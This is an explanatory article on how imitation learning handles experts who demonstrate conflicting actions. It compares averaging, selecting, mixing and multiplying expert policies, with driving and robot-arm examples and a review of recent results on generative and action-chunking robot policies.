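# Conflicting Expert Actions in Imitation Learning: Selecting, Averaging and Outperforming Every Expert

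## What is imitation learning, and why do experts contradict each other?

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a system, called the learner, to copy experts. An expert shows what to do in various situations, and the learner fits a rule that reproduces those actions. The expert is often a person, but the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) counts any experienced agent, so a planning program or an existing neural network can be one too. An early success was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1980s. Its small neural network learned to turn images of the road into steering commands and drove a vehicle across North America (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018).

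Suppose two drivers each come up behind a stationary car in the middle of the road. One passes safely on the left, the other on the right. A learner that trains on both drivers now has two labels, left and right, for practically the same view. It could pick one, steer by the average and head straight for the stationary car, or keep the two as separate alternatives.

Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, use almost this example and warn that such data degrade the learner unless something filters or aggregates the labels. Osa and colleagues observe that many methods assume a single expert, so the issue never arises for them. *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2019) describes older work by Sammut and colleagues with pilots who all flew the same flight plan. Their control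 inputs varied so much that it was more practical to learn from one flight and discard the rest.

### The basic terms, on one stretch of road

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses a driving task that fits the two drivers well. A vehicle has to weave along a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car roughly every 30 meters, in a randomly chosen lane. The *state* is the full situation, including things no sensor picks up. The *observation* is the part the learner sees, which here is seven numbers: the distance from the median, the heading, the speed, the distances to the two edges of the lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. A *policy* is a rule that maps the observation to an action (here, a steering angle and a speed) or to a probability distribution over actions.

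A *reward* scores each step, such as a point for every meter of progress and a large penalty for a crash. In imitation learning the learner normally has no access to rewards, and much of the appeal is that nobody has to define a score for good driving. The *value function* of a policy gives the total future reward to expect from a state if the vehicle follows that policy from there on, usually with later rewards discounted. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives an example in which three routes lead on from a state, worth 5, 10 and −5. A policy that takes them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time has a value of 0.5 in that state, and one that takes them 20, 70 and 10 percent of the time has a value of 7.5. If each policy is a driver, comparing their values shows which one should drive from this point on, though the better choice can change a hundred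 meters down the road.

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It splits the experts' drives into pairs of observation and action, then fits a policy to the pairs by supervised learning. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common loss is the squared difference between the learner's angle and the expert's. When two drivers disagree, the mean of their angles minimizes this loss. For a finite set of actions, the loss is −ln π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to the expert's action a in state s. The method is still in use. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how current generalist robot policies are trained by behavior cloning on large collections of human demonstrations.

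### Why errors compound, and what DAgger does about it

A cloned policy is trained only on situations the experts encountered. If it steers slightly too far to the right, a second later the vehicle is closer to the curb than any expert let it get. The training data contain no examples of that view, so the next command is likely to be worse than the last, a problem called compounding error.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard bound on a learner's mistakes. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations its expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes never led to situations the expert hadn't visited.

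Steering is harder still because a steering angle is continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the penalty can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and consistent and the physical system damps small disturbances. They contrast this with discrete actions, where the penalty grows at most polynomially and a suitable loss can sometimes remove it. The exponential result applies to learners whose policies are also smooth and deterministic; more elaborate policies, or expert data that spread widely enough, can avoid it. Errors can compound this way even with a single expert, but when experts conflict and the learner resolves the conflict badly, that adds another error that can affect later steering commands.

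Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. The learner trains on the expert's drives and then drives itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the old data and the new labels together, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can keep partial control, with a coin toss at every step deciding whether to execute the expert's action or the learner's, never a blend. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner brings about, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over right afterwards. If experts recover quickly, u is small and growth is linear in T. If one wrong turn ruins the whole drive, u can grow with T as well, and the guarantee is no better than before.

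People have trouble acting as the expert in this procedure, because they have to say how they would steer a vehicle that does not respond to their steering. Kelly and colleagues therefore developed *human-gated DAgger* (HG-DAgger), which lets the human decide when to step in. The learner drives until the human judges the situation unsafe, then the human takes full control and steers back to safety. Only the actions from those recoveries become new labels. On the road with the stationary cars, HG-DAgger policies improved faster and more steadily than those from DAgger or behavior cloning, measured by both collisions and road departures. The DAgger policies became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the human lost control of the wheel.

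DAgger's labeling step also needs a single, unambiguous expert action for each state, as Santana points out. With two drivers in the passenger seat, one may call left and the other right in any situation the learner gets into.

### Five causes of conflict

Some conflicts are mistakes, such as overshooting a turn, hesitating or jerking the controls. If these errors scatter evenly around the right action, collecting more labels helps, and so does averaging them. But some movements that look like noise are useful. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) collected one demonstration each from 40 non-experts who guided a robot through pouring toppings on ice cream. Of these, 34 succeeded, but the motions were noisy and followed a variety of strategies. Fourteen people shook the jar a little to test the grip, a safety check that would be lost if the shaking were smoothed away. Seventeen poured out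 a few toppings first to see whether the jar was in the right place.

Sometimes one expert is better in a given state. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that experts tend to be strong in particular contexts and weaker outside them, and points to driving data from people of very uneven skill. It distinguishes an expert's overall expertise, meaning the share of that expert's actions that come from the optimal policy, from a score for one action in one state. A driver with an overall expertise of 0.9 can still be the wrong one to copy at a particular obstacle. The paper's model assumes that all experts draw on the same good policy and the same bad one, only in different proportions, so it cannot represent one driver who is best on bends and another who is best in traffic. Where the better expert is identifiable, the natural remedy is to select that expert's action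 and drop the other.

In other conflicts, no expert is wrong. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022), people used a simulated robot arm to fit a round nut onto a peg. One operator reached down and then across the table, while another moved across and then down, and both routes work. A policy trained on the first operator's demonstrations succeeded 13.3 percent of the time. Adding ten more demonstrations from the same operator raised that to 26.7 percent, while adding ten from the second operator instead cut it to 7.3 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, because these figures are averages of three training runs with a wide spread and the second operator may also have been less skilled. Still, a learner in this position needs to commit to one route, and which one it picks hardly matters.

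An expert may also act on something that the learner's observation omits. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a human driver who hears car horns and a learner that has only cameras. In its toy version, there may or may not be a car in front, behind and to the side, each with even odds. The horn sounds when an odd number of the three are present, and the driver, who acts exactly when it sounds, is always right. A learner that sees all three positions can work out whether the horn sounded and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, every possible policy scores 0.5, which is chance. The recordings would then show the same camera view with opposite actions half the time, so a single driver would look like two who disagree. Adding a side camera fixes this, which no treatment of the labels can do.

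A learner can sometimes use memory to make up for the missing sensor. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) deals with robots that must pull objects out of a pile, where two states that need different actions can look identical to the learner. Its system gives the learner a history of observations and a motion plan from the initial scene. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found that a learner given a history but trained only on recordings treats its own past actions as if they were the expert's, and may keep repeating them. Methods such as DAgger, in which the learner acts during training, handle this better.

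Even a single human expert with no private information causes some of this trouble. Lazzati and colleagues found that in a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. An expert with more information can also be worse to copy. When Gawas and colleagues trained learners to assign patients to physicians, experts that planned under uncertainty produced better learners than experts with perfect foresight.

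Finally, experts may want different things. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, imagine one driver who cares about speed and another who cares about safety. A learner trained on their pooled data drives fast in some states and cautiously in others, which serves neither aim. The paper proves that such a policy can be worse than an available alternative on every objective. The remedy in this case is to keep the two drivers' data separate, at least where they disagree, and let someone choose between them.

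The right remedy depends largely on why the experts disagree, and a remedy that suits one cause can do harm under another. Averaging cancels random slips, but it gives a bad action when experts choose different good routes. The labels don't show the cause, because steering left and steering right at the stationary car are recorded as the same pair of numbers whether a driver slipped, heard a horn or was in a hurry. Finding the cause usually requires a reward, a record of who gave which label, or knowledge of what each expert could see. Real collections of demonstrations probably contain several of the five causes at once.

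### When are two situations the same?

All of this requires noticing the conflict first. That is easy in chess, where the same position can come up twice, but on the road the same situation practically never repeats exactly. A continuous quantity takes any exact value with probability zero, so one driver's data may have the obstacle at 12.31 meters and the other's at 12.34, and a search for exact matches will find no conflicts.

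Rounding is of limited help. Dividing each of the seven numbers in the HG-DAgger task into ten bins gives ten million cells, for a training set of roughly 20,000 labels. Real driving would reach only a small fraction of those cells, but many of the cells it reached would still hold a single label. The basic method of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues assumes a finite list of states, so it can flag a state as contested when two experts' data show different actions there. Gandhi and colleagues, who work with robot arms, compare each new action with an existing policy's prediction and count a difference only in states familiar to that policy.

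Both "similar" and "different" need definitions. Too strict a definition of similarity hides every conflict, while one that is too loose creates false ones. For example, it could match a driver who is swerving 12 meters from the obstacle with a driver who is 40 meters away and has no reason to swerve yet.

Once a conflict has been identified, three questions remain. How should the learner resolve it? When is it better to select one expert's action, and when is it better to average them? Can the learner outperform every expert it copied? If one driver is better on bends and the other in traffic, a learner that follows each in the right place could outperform both.

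## When does averaging experts' actions help, and when does it fail?

Averaging is rarely a deliberate choice. It comes with the squared-error loss, whether or not anybody wanted a compromise.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

Take a single observation, the view of the stationary car, and let a be the angle that an expert steers there. It varies from driver to driver and has mean ā. The learner has to output one angle f, and its expected squared error is E[(f − a)²]. Write f − a as (f − ā) + (ā − a) and expand the square. The cross term is 2(f − ā) · E[ā − a], which is zero because ā is the mean of a. That leaves

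E[(f − a)²] = (f − ā)² + Var(a).

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the loss is smallest at f = ā. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives the same result for neural networks in general, assuming unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function. A real network also blends in labels from neighboring observations, but it still approximates the conditional mean, which is the average action given the observation.

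Now suppose that half the drivers steer 20 degrees left (−20), the other half steer 20 degrees right (+20), and any angle within 10 degrees of straight ahead hits the car. The mean is 0, which steers straight into the car. An uneven split can still cause a crash. If a share p of the drivers steers left, the mean is 20 − 40p, which is in the crash zone for every p from 0.25 to 0.75. If 80 percent steer left, the mean is −12, which is only 2 degrees outside the crash zone, while the experts' own angles are 10 degrees outside it.

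The training loss does not show when averaging fails. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the smallest achievable loss into the variance within each mode (a cluster of similar actions) and the variance between the modes' means. If each driver's steering has random errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the variance within a mode is 9 and the variance between modes is 400. The learner that steers straight at the car then has an expected loss of 409. A learner that always steers +20 passes safely nearly every time, but its expected loss is 809, about twice as high.

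The leftover error doesn't show whether the experts' actions form separate clusters either. Bishop notes that least squares recovers only a mean and an average variance, so two tight clusters at −20 and +20 look the same as one broad cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 20.

*ABC* (2022) reproduced the failure in a simple navigation task with two targets. When trained on the combined data for both targets, behavior cloning earned no meaningful reward, while a learner designed to settle on one mode succeeded. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found the same failure on a physical surgical robot that had two valid ways to grasp tissue. The policy that averaged the two grasps never succeeded. Another policy, which had lost one of the grasps during training, succeeded 85 percent of the time, so here a learner could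 do well by committing to one option without representing both.

### The convexity condition

Averaging is safe when the set of good actions is *convex*, meaning that for any two actions a and b in the set and any weight w between 0 and 1, the blend wa + (1 − w)b is also in the set. On an empty bend where any steering angle from 12 to 18 degrees keeps the vehicle in its lane, every average of good angles is also between 12 and 18 degrees, so it is good too. The stationary car makes some angles in the middle of that range unsafe, so averaging good angles from either side can produce an unsafe one.

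Robot arms have the same problem even when there is no obstacle. An arm with two links, each of length 1, can put its hand 1.41 units straight ahead by setting the shoulder to +45 degrees and the elbow to −90, or the shoulder to −45 and the elbow to +90. Averaging the two solutions sets both joints to zero, which straightens the arm and overshoots the target by 0.59 units.

Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, measured the error from averaging on a simulated arm with three joints and a total reach of 2.5 units. Ghahramani fitted 60 Gaussian clusters to 1,000 pairs of hand position and joint angles, then compared three ways of choosing joint angles from the model. The conditional mean missed the target by 1.128 units (root mean square), nearly half the arm's reach. A random sample missed by 0.247, and the mean of the most probable cluster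 missed by 0.134. All three methods used the same fitted model, so the difference comes entirely from how they turned its output into an action. The results suggest a general policy of selecting between clusters and averaging within one.

Convexity is sufficient for averaging to work, but averaging often works without it. Two drivers who both pass on the right, at +15 and +25, average to a valid +20. Averaging fails when the mean of the experts' actions falls in a gap between valid actions. Datres and colleagues regard success without convexity as luck, since it depends on the in-between action happening to be valid. Such luck may be common. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) replaced sampled actions with the mean of 64 samples on three robot benchmarks, and success barely fell.

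The condition also depends on how the actions are written. Compass headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree average to 180, the opposite direction, while the same headings written as −1 and +1 average to 0. The condition applies to the whole action, so checking each component separately can miss a failure. If one driver brakes to a stop without turning and the other swerves 20 degrees at 30 km/h, the mean is a 10-degree turn at 15 km/h, which hits the car.

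### One right answer and several noisy experts

Averaging looks much better when the experts are trying to do the same thing. Suppose four experts aim at the same correct angle, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 degrees. A learner that copies one of them at random has an expected squared error of 4² = 16. Averaging the four reduces this to 16/4 = 4, and averaging n such experts reduces it to 16/n.

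A perfect selector, one that always finds the closest of the four, does better still. If the errors are normally distributed, its expected squared error is 16 times the integral of 2x · P(|Z| > x)⁴ over positive x, where Z is a standard normal variable. The integral is about 0.121, so the expected squared error is about 1.9, less than half that of the mean.

But finding the closest expert requires the correct angle or a very good substitute for it. If the selector finds the closest expert 85 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, its expected error is 0.85 × 1.93 + 0.15 × 16, or about 4.0, which is about the same as the mean's. If its score carries no information, its expected error is 16. In this setting, selecting beats averaging, which needs no score, only when the selector's score is very informative.

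The general reason why averaging beats a random pick is Jensen's inequality. For any convex cost c, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points,

c(mean of the actions) ≤ mean of c(each action).

The right-hand side equals the expected loss from picking an expert at random. For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby calculated the gap between the two sides in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. The squared error of the mean equals the experts' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is their average squared distance from their own mean.

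Suppose the correct angle is 15 and the experts give 12, 15, 17 and 20. Their squared errors are 9, 0, 4 and 25, which average 9.5. Their mean is 16, and their squared distances from it are 16, 1, 1 and 16, which average 8.5. The mean's squared error is 1, which is 9.5 minus 8.5, as the formula requires. That is far below the experts' average error, but one expert was exactly right. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the mean does at least as well as the experts do on average, so a lucky or skilled expert can still do better than the mean.

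With absolute error, the gain can vanish. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* points out that averaging must beat the average judge if two estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth. If one driver is 2 degrees too far right and another is 6 degrees too far right, their mean is off by 4, the same as the average of their errors. If the first driver were instead 2 degrees too far left, the mean would be off by only 2, while the average error would still be 4.

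None of this helps the two drivers at the stationary car, because the cost of a crash is not convex. It is 0 at −20 and +20 but 1 at their mean. (The two conditions are closely related, because if a cost is convex, the actions that cost less than any fixed limit form a convex set.) The formula for squared error still holds there, but it is badly misleading. Measured against a target of +20, the drivers' average squared error is 800 and their disagreement is 400, so averaging halves the squared error even though the averaged action hits the car.

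Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the form of Krogh and Vedelsby's result often cited as the reason all ensembles work applies only to squared loss combined with the arithmetic mean. With a loss that counts wrong answers, disagreement can help or hurt. Suppose three independent experts vote between left and right when only one side is open. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than following any one of them.

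### What averaging cannot remove

The 16/n rule needs errors that are independent and centered on the truth. Yaniv et al. (2012) break an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and averaging shrinks only the random error. If all the experts share a bias b, the expected squared error of the mean of n experts is

b² + σ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the random part. Let every driver in the earlier example sit in the same badly mounted seat and steer 3 degrees too far right. One driver has an expected squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, four have 13, and a hundred have 9.16. No number of drivers will bring it below 9. Selecting fares somewhat better here, since a perfect selector could pick whoever happened to slip to the left, but it again needs a score that doesn't share the bias.

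Shared bias is hard to spot because it makes experts agree. Krogh and Vedelsby observe that the members of a strongly biased ensemble give very similar outputs, so there is little disagreement to subtract from their average error, and averaging gains almost nothing. Averaging helps more when errors are only partly shared, but still less than when they are uncorrelated. If the errors of any two of the four experts have a correlation of 0.5, the mean's expected squared error is 10, compared with 4 for uncorrelated errors.

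In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) combined an expert pilot's repeated aerobatic maneuvers with a radio-controlled helicopter, treating each flight as a noisy copy of one intended path. They warn against just averaging the helicopter's states at each moment. The pilot flies at a slightly different pace each time, so the same second can fall in different parts of the maneuver, and the averaged path may be physically impossible to fly. Their algorithm stretches the recordings in time until they line up, then looks for the most likely path that also obeys an approximate model of the helicopter's dynamics. It models the slow sideways drift in each recording separately, because errors that persist from one moment to the next don't behave like independent noise.

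The resulting flights were better than the pilot's own demonstrations. For the tic-toc, a maneuver in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, target paths written by hand had failed repeatedly, but the path inferred from the pilot's flights worked on the first attempt. This is good evidence that combining flawed attempts at the same maneuver can recover a path better than any of them, but averaging doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers also incorporated the pilot's advice that the helicopter should stay in place during some maneuvers, and a computer flew the helicopter, recalculating its controls many times a second.

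### When the experts are not equally good

Equal weights make sense for equally noisy experts. If two experts are independent and unbiased, and their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the mean of their actions has an expected squared error of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. The mean is more accurate than the better expert as long as the worse expert's standard deviation is less than about 1.73 times as large, and less accurate beyond that.

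Research on human forecasts suggests the same. According to Soll (2013), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, studies usually find that averaging beats following a single perceived expert, though following one can work well when skill varies widely and the better judges can be identified. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a compromise in which Soll and coauthors ranked judges by past accuracy and recommended averaging only the top ones.

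Weighted averaging is another compromise between selecting one expert and averaging them all equally. If the experts' errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ². For example, if one expert has a standard deviation of 1 degree and three have 8, the plain mean has an expected squared error of about 12, the best expert alone has 1, and the weighted mean has 0.96, so nearly all of the gain comes from knowing which expert is best. Krogh and Vedelsby add that the best weight for an expert can be zero if that expert is bad enough or too similar to the others.

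### Picking the highest score picks the overrated

Selectors usually work from estimated scores, such as estimates of the drivers' value functions. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because an expert is more likely to be selected when its score is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that an option chosen this way should be expected to turn out worse than estimated.

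If three drivers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top score exceeds that driver's true value by 0.85 on average. With ten drivers, the excess is 1.54. This overestimate doesn't make the driving worse, because the drivers are equally good. The excess shrinks as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms.

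Selecting the expert with the top score is most harmful when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the best driver has a true value of 10 and a long record, so the error in that driver's score has a standard deviation of only 1. Five other drivers have a true value of 8 and short records, so their errors have a standard deviation of 5. The best driver then gets the top score only about 13 percent of the time, while picking at random would find that driver about 17 percent of the time. A policy that selects afresh in every state faces this problem at every step, and its scores are noisiest in rarely visited states.

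One remedy is to trust noisier scores less. A statistician's post, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In its simplest form, this analysis pulls each score toward the group average, and pulls noisier scores harder. Suppose the drivers' true values scatter around 8 with a standard deviation of 2. A short-record driver who scores 16 drops to 8 + 4/(4 + 25) × 8, or 9.1. The long-record driver who scores 10 drops only to 8 + 4/(4 + 1) × 2, or 9.6, and now ranks first. The correction depends on a reasonable guess at how much the drivers' true values vary and how noisy each score is.

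### Averaging, mixing and multiplying

Experts can also supply probability distributions over actions, which allows more ways to combine them. *Averaging* takes the mean of the actions themselves. *Mixing* takes a weighted mean of the probabilities, w₁π₁(a | s) + w₂π₂(a | s), where the weights sum to one. *Multiplying* takes the product π₁(a | s) · π₂(a | s) and rescales it so that the total probability is one.

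For the two drivers at the stationary car, an even mixture steers −20 half the time and +20 half the time. It never steers 0, because every action comes from one of the experts. With a finite list of actions, training by cross-entropy gives a mixture automatically. As Bishop shows, the network's outputs then approach the probability of each action, so the conditional mean doesn't blend the experts' actions as it does with steering angles. A continuous policy can also keep several modes if it outputs a distribution instead of a single angle.

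Distributions are easy to average in the wrong way. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares mixing, which averages the experts' probabilities, with averaging their quantiles, such as their medians or 90th percentiles. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. That is attractive for forecasting economic growth, the paper's own application, but it can be dangerous in driving. If two drivers' steering angles cluster around −20 and +20, each with a standard deviation of 3, averaging quantiles gives a single narrow cluster around 0, which steers the car into the obstacle.

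Mixing can fail because it keeps giving weight to bad experts. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) warn in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* that a fixed weighted mixture can be quite bad even if only one expert is bad. Suppose three drivers never crash and a fourth crashes at every obstacle. If the learner picks one of the four at random at each obstacle, it survives ten obstacles with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. Picking one driver at random for the whole trip raises that to 75 percent, but the expected return of such a mixture is only the average of the experts' returns, so it cannot beat the best expert.

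Multiplying the experts' action probabilities lets any expert veto an action by giving it zero probability. Suppose two drivers each brake with probability 0.4, but otherwise one swerves left and the other swerves right. The mixture brakes 40 percent of the time. The product always brakes, because braking is the only action that both drivers consider possible. This veto is attractive when the experts know about different dangers.

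Cheng and colleagues point out that multiplying action probabilities fails to combine two deterministic experts. If one always steers −20 and the other always steers +20, the product is zero everywhere and can't be rescaled into a distribution. Giving both drivers a little spread is in one way worse. If their actions follow normal distributions centered on −20 and +20, each with a standard deviation of 3, the rescaled product is a normal distribution centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.1. The learner then steers into the car, and its actions vary less than either driver's.

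### Dithering between two good plans

Sampling only actions that some expert would take still doesn't guarantee safety, because passing a car takes more than one action. Suppose the vehicle must move at least 2 meters to one side in its remaining 16 steps. Each command from the left-hand driver moves it 25 centimeters left, and each from the right-hand driver moves it the same distance right. Following either driver throughout moves the vehicle 4 meters, twice the minimum.

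If the learner tosses a coin at every step to decide which driver to follow, most of the moves cancel. The standard deviation of the final position is 25 × √16 = 100 centimeters, and the vehicle clears the car only if at least 12 of the 16 moves go the same way. This happens about 8 percent of the time, so the learner crashes about 92 percent of the time, even though every command came from an expert who would have passed safely.

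This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that each driver sticks to the same side wherever the vehicle is. Sensible drivers who preferred the right would often switch to the left once the vehicle had drifted a meter that way. Recorded data can have a similar stabilizing effect. The only drivers recorded a meter to the left were passing on that side, so a policy cloned from them will mostly continue left. Dithering is most dangerous early on, while both plans still look equally good, and it may waste time the vehicle needs.

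The usual solution is to choose once and keep that choice for a while. The learner can draw one expert for each maneuver, or predict a short sequence of actions at once, which Datres and colleagues credit with making behavior more coherent over time. A drawback of committing is that the vehicle may need to abandon its plan if a pedestrian steps out.

### Which to choose

The choices below assume that the experts share a goal. If their goals differ, a compromise between those goals can make sense even where averaging their actions doesn't.

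| Condition | Better choice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One correct action, with independent errors of similar size | Average | Any bias that all the experts share remains |
| One correct action, with experts of known but unequal accuracy | Weighted average, or the average of the top few | Past accuracy may not carry over to this state |
| One expert clearly better here, and a reliable score to show it | Select that expert's action | Noisy scores favor overrated experts |
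| Scores barely better than guesses, and a convex set of good actions | Average | One very bad expert can drag the mean away |
| Several separate clusters of good actions | Select one cluster and average only within it | Changing clusters at each step causes dithering |
| A finite list of actions, with experts of similar quality | Mix, or take the most probable action | A fixed mixture keeps following a bad expert |
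| Overlapping distributions from experts who each know of different dangers | Multiply | With little overlap, the result is undefined or lands between the experts |
| Plans that take many steps to carry out | Choose one plan and hold it | The situation may change before the plan ends |
| The same bias in every expert | Get outside information, such as a reward | More experts of the same kind will not help |

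## How much do conflicting actions hurt robots trained by averaging?

Many roboticists have stopped training policies to output a single action under squared error and now train *generative policies*, which represent a distribution of actions and sample from it. Recent experiments suggest that avoiding averaging explains little of generative policies' advantage on standard robot benchmarks, although it is the usual explanation for their success. Averaging does cause failures when experts choose conflicting actions at the same point.

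### Keeping several actions apart

An early design is Bishop's mixture density network, which outputs several bell curves instead of one angle. Each curve k has a weight w, a center μ and a width σ, and the probability density of an angle a is

p(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ · N(a; μₖ, σₖ²).

Training minimizes −ln p at the experts' angles. At the stationary car, a well-trained network puts half the weight near −20 degrees and half near +20. The learner can then sample an angle or steer to the center of the curve with the most weight. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, which is awkward when the number of good routes is unknown.

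Florence and colleagues' implicit behavior cloning drops that requirement. The network takes an observation and a candidate action and outputs an energy, a number that should be low for actions an expert would take. Two good routes then appear as two separate regions of low energy. However, the learner has to search for a low-energy action every time it acts. Diffusion Policy, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the search with a learned procedure that turns random noise into an action.

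### From random noise to one steering angle

A flow policy is a close relative of Diffusion Policy and a little easier to follow. Each training step takes an expert's action a for an observation o, draws a random action z from a normal distribution, and draws a random number t between 0 and 1. It then blends the two actions:

x = ta + (1 − t)z.

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the expert's action. The network receives x, t and o, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, by minimizing squared error. To act, the learner draws fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a short way in the predicted direction.

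Squared error still produces an average here, but the average is over directions and depends on the current noisy action, x. With two equally common angles and noise with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the ideal direction, in units of 20 degrees, is (m − x)/(1 − t), where m = tanh(tx/(1 − t)²) is the average expert action given x.

If the first draw is 6 degrees to the right, the angle goes 6.0, 5.3, 4.8, 4.3, 4.1, 4.5, 6.1, 10.4, 15.2, 20.0 over nine steps. Early on, the noisy angle carries almost no information about which driver it belongs to, so the policy moves it toward the mean. Halfway through, the slight lean to the right becomes informative, and the policy moves the angle toward 20. A draw 6 degrees to the left mirrors this path and ends at −20. A draw of exactly 0 stays at 0, and the vehicle hits the car.

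The variety therefore comes entirely from the random starting point, as Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy*. Diffusion policies use the same principle, but they blend action and noise in different proportions, often predict the noise itself, and usually take more steps. In one comparison, Jia and colleagues used 40 to 100 steps for diffusion policies and 10 for flow policies.

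### Predicting a stretch of actions at once

Most current policies avoid dithering by predicting an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. In the earlier coin-toss example, drawing again at each of the 16 steps avoided a crash about 8 percent of the time. Holding each draw for 8 steps raised that to 50 percent, and holding one draw for all 16 steps raised it to 100 percent.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied chunking in simulated manipulation tasks with scripted experts that imitate the smooth, varied motions of people. On two tasks, policies that predicted and executed 25 actions at a time worked, while policies that predicted one action at a time almost completely failed. A shortage of data can't explain that failure, because the scripts can generate unlimited new demonstrations.

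One possible reason is that the expert follows a plan that the current observation doesn't reveal. To test this, Park and Levine made the scripted expert draw a new plan at every step, so it had no lasting plan to follow. The gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. Hidden plans seem to be part of the problem, and so may errors that build up from acting on a new sample at every step.

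Chunks overlap if the learner predicts a new one before the old one runs out. The learner can then average all its predictions for the present moment, a technique called temporal ensembling. Averaging gives smoother motion, but if the old chunk passes the car on the left and the new one passes it on the right, their mean steers into the car. The learner can instead follow one sampled chunk and discard the others. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) did this on their real robot in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*. Their policies predicted 16 actions, executed the first eight in about a quarter of a second, and then predicted again.

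Zhou and colleagues also ran a related comparison in simulation, using three large pretrained robot policies. Each time the robot planned, it followed either one sampled chunk or the average of 16 chunks sampled from the same observation.

| Policy and benchmark | Success with one chunk (%) | Success with mean of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, 24 RoboCasa-GR1 tasks | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| π0.5, 40 LIBERO tasks | 97.3 | 97.3 |
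| Cosmos3-Nano, 10 LIBERO tasks | 96.0 | 98.0 |

Each figure comes from a single evaluation run. On RoboCasa-GR1, with about 480 attempts per condition, the gain of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of roughly 3 points, so it is no evidence that averaging helps, though it does suggest that averaging did little harm. The result may not hold for temporal ensembling, because chunks predicted at different moments start from different observations and may disagree more.

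### Regression and generative policies on 28 benchmarks

Averaging the samples of generative policies didn't ruin them, though it should have if they succeeded by keeping conflicting actions apart. This result fits the findings of *Much Ado About Noising*, in which Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with regression policies on 28 benchmarks. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), operating kitchen fixtures, hanging a tool on a frame (Tool-Hang) and turning objects with a robotic hand. Some policies received exact positions, and others received images, point clouds or language instructions.

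Pan and colleagues trained each of three modern architectures both as a flow policy and as a regression policy. They could do this because a flow network becomes a regression network when its noise input and its t are fixed at zero. They suspect that earlier studies had often paired generative policies with better networks. With the same networks, flow policies beat regression by more than 5 percent on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision, like Tool-Hang. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, a standard example of a task with several good routes.

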